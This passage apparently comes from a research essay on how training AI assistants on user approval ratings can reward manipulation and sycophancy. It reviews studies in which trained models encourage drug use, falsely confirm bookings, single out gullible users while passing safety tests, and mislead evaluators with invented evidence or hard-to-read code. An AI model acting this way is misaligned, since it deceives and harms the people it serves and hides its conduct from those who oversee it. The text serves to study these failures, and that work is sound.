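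| Illustrative numbers | Neutral offer | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 100 | 100 |
| Bought insurance | 20 | 50 |
| Satisfied buyers | 18 | 45 |
| Satisfied non-buyers | 72 | 45 |
| Satisfied in total | 90 | 90 |

The approval rate is 90% both times, although the stories changed the decisions of about 30 people. Looking at buyers and non-buyers separately does not reveal the change, since nine in ten are satisfied in every category. The company also cannot tell which 30 of the 50 buyers would otherwise have declined. If the stories also put off some people who would have bought, they changed more than 30 decisions.

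The sales figures show that the way the assistant presented the insurance mattered a great deal, though this does not necessarily mean that the company manipulated 30 people. That is a reason to examine the presentation, which someone who saw only the approval figures would not have.

If fear makes the buyers a little more grateful, so that 48 of the 50 are satisfied instead of 45, the group that heard the stories gives 93 approvals and the other group gives 90. If three of those 93 travellers then realise what the assistant was doing and withdraw their approval, the total falls to 90, and the company sees no difference between the groups even though three people have objected.

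### When users notice the route

The argument's assumption doesn't hold for those three travellers, because their ratings depend on the decision, how they feel about it, and how the assistant treated them. Real users' ratings sometimes depend on how they were treated too. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Gooding and Grefenstette provide better evidence that ratings contain information about how a conversation reached its outcome. They built a model that used only measurements of how the conversation went, such as how much the assistant repeated itself, how long replies took and how far the discussion drifted from the user's goal, and not what people said. Given two conversations with different ratings, it picked the higher-rated one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that read the full transcripts was right 70% of the time,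 and combining the two raised this to 80%.

However, these measurements mostly pick up friction, and an assistant can pressure a user without causing any. Conversations with more turns tended to get lower ratings. If that pattern holds for bookings, an assistant that saves a turn by making insurance part of the payment step could get slightly higher ratings than one that stops to ask. Even a user who notices the pressure may not mind it enough to lower her rating of a conversation that found her a good flight.

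### Which self does the judging

In the derivation, the assistant could raise its rating by changing the traveller's state of mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility in general. A reward function is a rule that scores what an AI does, here by how the person would evaluate it. Most training methods assume this rule stays fixed. The paper lets it depend on the person's "cognitive state" (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the AI's actions can change. An AI can then get a higher score either by doing what the person wants or by changing what the person would score highly.

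In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and at −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. But seeing one turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at 100. The total over three steps therefore depends on whether it uses Bob's initial scores or his scores as a believer.

| Who scores all three steps? | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
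|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

A system that maximises the total score will leave Bob alone only if his original self does the scoring. If he scores each step as it comes, stopping sooner would help, because over two steps leaving him alone scores 20 and the alternative scores 0. Shorter periods don't always help, because users click on clickbait immediately and lose trust only later.

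Carroll and colleagues match these ways of scoring to approval signals, but warn that the match depends on simplifying assumptions. If users rate each answer as they go, the developer collects the judgement of the person at each step. A single rating at the end of a conversation records the final self's judgement, as does the traveller's thumbs-up after her holiday. Ordinary comparisons between answers are also closest to final-self scoring, because raters choose after reading, when the text may already have influenced them. Scoring by the final self gives an AI the strongest incentive to influence people, because the earlier self has no say. Experiments with simulated users, including the one with the false booking confirmations, suggest that models can learn to exploit such incentives.

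People can have good reasons to change, so relying on a user's earlier self is not necessarily safer. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage patterns he might otherwise have come to question.

They also describe Diana, who is tired, lying on the couch and scrolling through bad news, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and would want one even for times when she is tired. Diana's scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would nevertheless side with the original Bob and the energised Diana, and no rule based only on the scores can produce both judgments.

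A critic could reply that the scores must be incomplete, because a full account of what Bob and Diana care about would show why the cases differ. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on this incompleteness, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice. Their model has no direct way for people to score the change in themselves, and they suggest that adding one might help capture whether an influence was legitimate. This is close to Christman's question of whether a person accepts how she came to want something.

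Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count, and find that each one either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule lets an AI act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction, so the AI would do nothing in both Bob's and Diana's cases.

They also define influence relative to inaction, so that a system influences someone if the person's way of evaluating things develops differently than it would have without the system. This would be a poor baseline for the traveller, since even a plain offer of insurance might change what she wants. Comparing the stories with a neutral offer shows what the stories added.

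### What Meta found in production

Meta had the users and the motive to train directly on approval. Nie and colleagues built models to predict users' reactions and considered using the predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning, but found several problems.

Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. A model trained on these reactions therefore learned to favour flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users also tended to react to concrete answers rather than to the clarifying questions that came before them, so the model favoured long answers over questions. This bias would be bad for the traveller, because asking whether her bank card already covers her may be the most useful thing an assistant could do.

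The models also relied too much on how satisfied a user had seemed in previous turns, and too little on the quality of the latest response. If a traveller was delighted with a cheap flight, for example, the sales pitch that followed could get a higher score. The share of positive reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions fairly well from the type of conversation alone.

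Nie and colleagues concluded that they should not optimise these signals directly. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons, but they kept two of the signals, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, as extra scores for ranking sample responses, and trained the assistant on the highest-ranked ones. User approval still influenced the model, but less directly, and the goal was still engagement.

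This was a sensible decision, but it addresses a different problem from the traveller's. The biases that Meta found make a thumbs-up a poor measure of how much someone liked a response. Removing them all would give Meta a better measure of liking, but the traveller really did like what she got.

Meta's most notable failure was the twelfth version of its assistant. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in a week-long test with real users. The team decided that it had trained the assistant too hard on an unreliable score, and limited this win rate to 65% for later versions. It discovered the fault because one measure of approval rose while another fell, which would not happen with a fault that users enjoy.

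## What happens when models are trained on user approval

Meta avoided rewarding its assistant directly for users' reactions. Williams and colleagues trained a model with this kind of reward, using simulated users, to find out what it would learn. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already gone through safety training and whose answers were almost all acceptable. After training on approval, the model told a simulated user recovering from addiction that taking heroin was a great idea.

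### How the experiment worked

The researchers built four settings, divided them into 28 topics such as gambling, theft and hotel reservations, and had another language model write roughly 128,000 opening situations. In the therapy setting, users describe a bad habit or a temptation and want the chatbot to support it. In the political setting, they ask about a controversial subject in a way that reveals their opinion. In the booking setting, which has the hidden error, the tool always fails. In the advice setting, users are undecided about something risky, such as gambling or skipping medication, and the assistant's answer affects whether they go ahead.

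A language model played each user and rated the assistant's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers scored each answer by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. For example, an answer scored 8.4 if the simulated user was 60% likely to give it an 8 and 40% likely to give it a 9. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They ignored the rest to roughly imitate real users, who seldom press either button.

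The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. It can use ratings of single answers, without comparing two answers to the same request. After each round of training, the model talked to a new batch of simulated users, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

### What the models learned

Harmful behaviour increased in all four settings, usually within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, violence and theft. The political chatbot, already fairly sycophantic, came to agree with even the most extreme views. Besides falsely confirming bookings, the booking assistant sometimes avoided admitting an error in less obvious ways, by carrying on as if nothing had happened or by talking the user out of booking. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2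 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

The advice setting most resembles the case of the traveller and her insurance. In one conversation, a transplant patient wonders about skipping a day of anti-rejection medicine. The trained assistant replies that one missed dose surely won't make a huge difference. The patient skips it and reports feeling free. The researchers had arranged for users who took the risky action to have a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users took the risky action. Training therefore rewarded the assistant for changing users' decisions in a way that left them pleased.

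The researchers also asked a model trained in the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, even when the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. This is a problem for accounts of manipulation that depend on what the influencer sincerely believes, such as Noggle's, because a tester who took the written reasoning at face value might have to conclude that the model was not manipulating the user. But such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is poor evidence of the model's sincerity or intentions.

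### Singling out two users in a hundred

In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful methods could win their approval. The assistant also saw notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

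Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them differently. The researchers showed it two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his sous-chef and his wife, with only the character traits in the notes changed. The model praised the independent man for facing his anger and offered to help him explore its causes. It told the gullible man that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

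The ratings explain why. A model that treated everyone alike would get the best ratings by giving responsible advice, because 98 users in 100 prefer it. A model that can tell users apart can get high ratings from all 100, even without an explicit warning that someone is gullible. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, the researchers replaced the description with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to infer from the user's next reply which group the user belonged to. It made more mistakes, but still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

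Williams and colleagues suspect that the number of gameable users matters more than their share of all users. A language model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. Likewise, a large company would have plenty of examples even if very few of its users were gameable.

This kind of targeting is hard to see in averages. If a model gives harmful advice to all of the gameable 2% of users and to nobody else, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing no harmful advice. Reading only badly rated conversations would be worse, because the gameable users are happy with the advice they got.

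Standard safety tests also missed it. The researchers ran one test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, which check whether a model adjusts its quiz answers or its comments on a piece of work to suit the user. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy setting, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
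| Therapy setting, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy setting, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored about the same on the tests as the original model, presumably because nothing in them resembled a gameable user. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training produced the best scores in the table but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers had a second model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which helped in some settings and made the behaviour subtler in others.

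### How much depends on the simulation

The researchers instructed some simulated users to like bad advice. In the overspending topic, for example, they specified that gameable users "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment therefore shows what training does with these users' ratings if such users exist, but not how many real people reward such advice. Some of the circumstances were artificial too, since real booking tools sometimes work and real risks sometimes go badly. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns.

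Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users would be enough. This is a good reply for the therapy setting, where they tested it. For the advice setting, they only suggest, without testing it, that a model might learn which users will be pleased after taking a risk. In the traveller's case, though, the assistant may not need to identify particular users, since almost any buyer would end up content.

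The researchers did not train on real users because of the cost and ethical problems. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. One was run by Chai Research, which had published a paper on training chatbots for engagement. Such training could have contributed to these cases, but nobody has shown that it did.

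### Convincing real evaluators

An experiment from the same period used real people, though they were paid evaluators, not users. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human preferences makes a model more accurate or just more convincing. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

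For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. They trained another on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

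| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in every case, but accuracy barely improved. The models learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read and passed the tests an evaluator was likely to try. Training made approval a worse measure of accuracy.

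The models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. Wen and colleagues could count the mistakes because every question had a known answer, but we have no known answer to check when judging whether a traveller weighed her reasons properly.

### OpenAI's two accounts

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached a product with 500 million weekly users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May, it explained more specifically that it had combined several changes, including ones to user feedback and memory, each of which had looked beneficial separately. A new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was only one of the rewards used in training. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been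 keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

This makes the episode weaker evidence against thumbs data than it first appears. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account covers what would have happened without the thumbs-based reward.

The evidence about testing is stronger. OpenAI's own test sets and its trial with users gave generally good results. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch checks didn't include a test for it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but they were worried about tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. After launch, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

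OpenAI noticed the problem over the first weekend by monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. Some users can evidently recognise excessive flattery, but they would have been less likely to notice subtler manipulation, such as a well-timed story about a hospital bill.

The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said that concerns about a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. This is probably the most useful change, because it allows someone to overrule user approval. The company's plan to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with flattery that people grow tired of, but not with cases like the traveller's, where the user stays satisfied.

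### Newer evidence on ratings and flattery

More recent models still tend to side with their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and warns that positive feedback could amplify this tendency. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, describes sycophancy as a predictable result of preference labels that reward affirmation.

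In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that the labels reward agreement with the user less than this explanation suggests. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 28.4% of cases and less in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in a collection from Anthropic and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared answers. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

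The collections differed most where agreeing with the user was a mistake. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Whether training on ratings produces flattery therefore seems to depend on who gives the ratings and what the developer asks them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these comparisons, so their results qualify the usual explanation of sycophancy without repeating the earlier experiments. They also measured only agreement, whereas the insurance stories did not involve agreeing with anything the traveller had said and moved her away from the choice she would have made.

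Replacing human raters with an AI judge can bring the problem back. The researchers asked a language model to write scoring rules for values such as empathy and supportiveness. Its rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on rules for 20 values they expected to encourage sycophancy. The small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. For 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

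Their largest effect involved no further training. When they placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average increase was about 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The result shows that these models change how much they agree with a user based on notes about that user, which is also how the model in the therapy experiment identified its 2% of users. The profiles were synthetic, and the result does not show that these models single out vulnerable people.

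### Who still trains on user ratings?

Outsiders cannot tell how much user ratings shape today's leading models. OpenAI has described its practice in spring 2025, when it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward and considered the data often useful. It promised to change how it collected and used feedback, but did not promise to stop training on it. Meta's more recent account describes only an indirect use of user reactions. Anthropic has crowd workers compare answers, which is different from having users rate their own conversations.

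A model may be better able to target individual users than paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. A user's assistant may have months of conversations and a file of notes about that user.

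## How people rate conversations that distort their judgement

Williams and colleagues had to instruct some of their simulated users to like bad advice. Sharma and colleagues looked for the same preference in real people by comparing users' ratings of Claude conversations that might have distorted their judgement with ratings of all other conversations. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic at the time.

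### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

The study is about "situational disempowerment", which is broader than manipulation. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. It would be reality distortion if an assistant led her to believe that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It would be value-judgement distortion if the assistant pressed her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment when she values the environment more. It would be action distortion if she was short of time, asked the assistant to draft a public comment, and sent one that does not express her view.

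A transcript seldom shows what a user really values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort the user's judgement. They graded it from none to severe. Suppose a user hears clicking sounds from her smart television and thinks her neighbour is spying on her. If the assistant tells her this is "absolutely possible" and lists the telltale signs, the conversation is rated moderate for reality distortion. A conversation in which the assistant spends 50 messages confirming a global conspiracy is rated severe. For value judgements and actions, the grade depends largely on how much the user leaves to the assistant, for instance by regularly asking whether she is a good person or what she should do.

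The researchers took 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They used one model to discard conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger model to grade the remaining 110,233. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The researchers also used the stronger model to look for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

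### What users approved of

To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate collection of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential, in ordinary use | Signs that it happened, in ordinary use | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs that it happened |
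|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Well below average |

Sharma and colleagues argue that users would have given lower ratings if they had noticed the potential for distortion and disliked it. That modest conclusion seems right. Ratings followed the same pattern in every subject area, so the pattern isn't simply due to people rating conversations about romantic relationships more generously.

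It is harder to tell whether people prefer such conversations, because each rating covers a whole conversation and there is no alternative answer to compare. Someone who asks whether her partner is manipulative may approve of a confident yes, but she might have approved just as much of being asked what had happened. People also choose whether to rate, and Anthropic warns in its summary of the research that the ratings probably over-represent conversations that went notably well or badly.

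Timing could also explain the above-average ratings. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025, and conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the same period. Signs of actual reality distortion increased sharply from June 2025 and appeared in about 1% of rated conversations in August, when 83.5% of all ratings were thumbs-up. Conversations concentrated in those months could be rated above the 79.8% average even if the distortion, or the potential for it, had no effect on users' ratings. Timing is less likely to explain the low ratings for distorted actions, because signs of those also became more common as overall ratings rose.

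Usage data weakly support the same conclusion as the ratings. In months when people talked to Claude more about mental health, for example, a larger share of those conversations had potential for distortion (a correlation of 0.92). For software development, the correlation was about as strong but negative. Sharma and colleagues point out that this pattern could occur even if users disliked potentially distorting conversations in every subject, as long as they disliked them less in some subjects than in others.

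### Regret and the thumbs-down

The right-hand column of the table covers the conspiracy believers and the senders of regretted messages described in the first section. The believers told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes", and some of them lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble. The senders told Claude they should have listened to their own intuition.

The difference in ratings does not show that people notice distorted actions more easily than distorted beliefs, because the grading model identified the two in different ways. It found distorted actions largely by looking for regret, so it would probably have missed a user who sent her sister a message that misrepresented her feelings and stayed pleased with it. It found distorted beliefs by looking for users who had adopted them, many of whom were grateful. It is plausible that people lower their ratings when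 they come to regret an influence and don't when they never recognise it, but this way of selecting cases makes that explanation close to true by definition.

People who regretted a message could have blamed themselves and still given Claude a thumbs-up for its prose, but many evidently did not. Approval ratings therefore contain information about influence that people regret soon enough to mention in the same conversation. A developer who looked only at ratings would find some of those cases, but would count many of the conspiracy conversations as successes.

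The result for value judgements deserves less weight than those for beliefs and actions, for which Sharma and colleagues had a handful of confirmed examples. They found no case of actual value-judgement distortion in the week of ordinary conversations, and no positive example to check the grading instructions against while tuning them. The low ratings are therefore for conversations that a model labelled using instructions that had not been checked against a confirmed case.

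The grades for potential are also rough. When a person graded 50 conversations on seven scales, the model's grade matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one step 96% of the time. A one-step difference can matter a good deal, because the ratings analysis included conversations graded "moderate" but left out those graded "mild".

### Distortion without manipulation

Many of the conversations in the study involve no manipulation under most philosophical accounts of it. Anthropic says in its summary that users "are not being passively manipulated". The users ask for verdicts and scripts and accept them with little resistance. Some of the high ratings may therefore come from people who asked a direct question and were glad to get a direct answer.

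That does not fully excuse the assistant. A user who describes being followed and asks "am I crazy?" wants to know whether she is, and "CONFIRMED" is a bad answer even if she invited it. On Klenk's account, an assistant that gives this answer because users like it could count as manipulative, since it disregards whether the answer reveals any reasons to her. But the study's categories do not distinguish that case from an honest mistake.

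The study's figures would probably not include the traveller who bought insurance, because the stories she heard were true, she never asked the assistant for a moral verdict or told it to decide for her, and she regretted nothing. The study is more likely to detect people who hand over their judgement than people whom an assistant steers while they think they are deciding for themselves.

### Testing a preference model

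Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would reward answers that distort judgement, as users seemed to. They used a standard model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with a message inviting a distorting answer, such as a request to confirm a suspicion. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew such an answer from a model told to validate users and tell them firmly what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not told to do this, then wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers picked the answer the preference model scored highest, first from small groups of answers and then from larger ones, up to all 32. The larger the group, the more the choice depends on the preference model. If the preference model gave distorting answers low scores, those answers should have become rarer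 as the groups grew.

The rate hardly changed. This is a little reassuring, because the raw ratings suggest that users favour such conversations, while the preference model did not favour them overall. But training with the preference model would not remove distorting answers either, and the model sometimes scored them above harmless alternatives.

One of those cases shows how hard it is to classify such answers. An overwhelmed user with a report due has not eaten by early afternoon and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop and eat immediately. The other also recommends eating, but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first at 0.84 and the second at −0.14. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, people would pick the first about 73% of the time, and it is not obvious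 that they would be wrong.

The grader, another language model, had labelled the first answer as supporting distortion. Sharma and colleagues admit that it sometimes labelled answers with identical advice differently depending on whether they included a phrase like "you know best", and sometimes gave different labels for no apparent reason. Labels this noisy could produce a flat result even if there were a modest preference one way or the other.

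### Advice that takes the user's side

These ratings lack a comparison, which experimenters can provide by randomly assigning people to receive different answers. Myra Cheng and colleagues did this with advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The final version, published in *Science* in March 2026, covers three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

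In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each conflict, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken their side. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or criticised it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had set up either to affirm users or to disagree with them. The affirming version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do. The researchers asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, to spare people distress and leave room for their opinions to change.

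| Effect of an affirming answer, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

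Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a critical answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one. So the answers they received affected what people wrote as well as their questionnaire responses, though the study did not track whether any real conflict ended differently.

The affirming answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, yet the people who received them thought they were better advice. The persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment similarly gave readers a one-sided picture of the books it was not promoting. In both cases, people could reason well about the information they had, but they lacked some of the relevant information.

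Participants judged the affirming and critical answers to be equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). One reason may be that assistants seldom say outright that the user is right. When one user described pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says that users know models flatter them but do not know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. In the second experiment, affirmation most affected the people who considered their adviser most objective.

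The same experiment gives another example of ratings that did not reflect influence. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less, rated it about two-thirds of a point lower, and were less inclined to come back. A developer comparing those scores would have concluded that the AI label mattered considerably, but it had no detectable effect on how much the reply changed participants' judgement of the conflict.

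Cheng and colleagues tested affirming and critical answers but had no neutral condition, which limits what we can learn about manipulation from their results. The affirming answers may have made people more self-righteous, or the critical ones may have humbled people who would otherwise have stayed as they were. Probably both happened, but without a baseline we cannot say how much either kind of answer changed people. Adding a neutral answer would not have been an easy fix, because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as quiet agreement.

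The live chats also had no forum verdict on who was at fault, so some of the people who came away more certain may have been right. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of distorted judgement, if one trusts Reddit's users to recognise bad behaviour, though the live chats do more to show that the effect extends to people's own lives.

### What users notice

Users can evidently spot some kinds of manipulation. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied which kinds by showing 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative answer and a neutral one. Participants said which answer they preferred, whether anything seemed manipulative, how it made them feel and what they would do about it.

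They readily noticed when a chatbot broke a strong social norm, for example by pretending to have professional authority or turning a conversation sexual. They also noticed prying questions, excessive confidence, unsupported agreement and signs of a commercial agenda. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or trusted the AI's judgement more than their own. The traveller was concentrating on a booking and could easily have mistaken the assistant's stories for concern.

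These participants also had an advantage over ordinary users, because they could see a neutral answer beside the manipulative one and the researchers had asked them to look for manipulation. With 34 people, the study can show what kinds of things users notice but not how often they notice them.

Most participants resisted the tactics they recognised as deceptive. A smaller group accepted or even preferred these tactics when they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. So a user who gives a manipulative answer a thumbs-up may have noticed the manipulation.

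Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on website design by Luguri and Strahilevitz, in which mild tricks more than doubled the number of people who signed up for a dubious service. Aggressive tricks provoked a backlash, but people often did not notice the mild ones. If users respond to chatbots in the same way, a developer who removes whatever users complain about will remove the aggressive tricks and keep the mild ones, which may be just as profitable.

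Outside the laboratory, some users deliberately test chatbots for sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) is based on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, written in the second half of 2025. Many users recognised sycophancy from stock praise, such as an answer that began by calling the question beautiful, and found it irritating. Others tested for it. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately gave it weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Some pretended to be somebody else, put the same question to a rival assistant, or changed the wording to see whether the answer changed too.

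All of these traps give the user something to compare the answer with. The start-up founder learned more from ChatGPT's praise for one bad idea than from its praise for any number of good ones, because the founder knew only in that case what an honest answer would have been. Few people will test an answer this way when they ask about travel insurance, and they can press a thumbs-up button without doing so.

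The forum posts cannot show how common such vigilance is, because Noshin and colleagues found them by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, and that search was unlikely to find people who had never noticed it. Just over 9% of the discussion, by a rough count of words, expressed serious concern, mostly that ChatGPT endorsed harmful thoughts or bad decisions.

Some users knew the assistant was flattering them and wanted it to. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation as emotional support, and Noshin and colleagues argue that developers should not try to remove it altogether. Other users described the same comfort as an addiction. A thumbs-up from someone who knowingly wants flattery looks the same in the developer's records as one from someone who believes the praise.

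## Whether delayed, informed or outside judgement closes the gap

If a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation misses manipulation, a developer could ask the user again later, ask her after explaining how the assistant influenced her, or have someone else read the transcript. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on easier cases than the traveller's.

### Asking later

A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast. A shopper who has just ordered a television does not yet know whether it does what she needs, so her rating reflects her expectations, which the assistant has just influenced. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such ratings rewards an assistant for making people too optimistic. They propose letting raters learn the outcome before they rate.

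The purchase outcomes are simulated because exposing real people to bad purchases would raise practical and ethical problems. A language model plays the customer, talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. It rates the service only after it is shown how the purchase turned out. The outcome does not depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant cannot raise its score by exaggerating.

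In the main setting, an online shop sells three versions of a product, and only the assistant can see their features. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues scored her outcome from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. If the product meets the requirement, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

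Training a small Llama model on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 among simulated customers, on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71. Models trained this way told customers that products had features they lacked. When customers instead rated the service after learning how their purchase had turned out, training produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but a positive benefit (0.18).

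The researchers then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, who shopped for imaginary products. Buyers rated the service once before and once after learning whether the product met their requirement.

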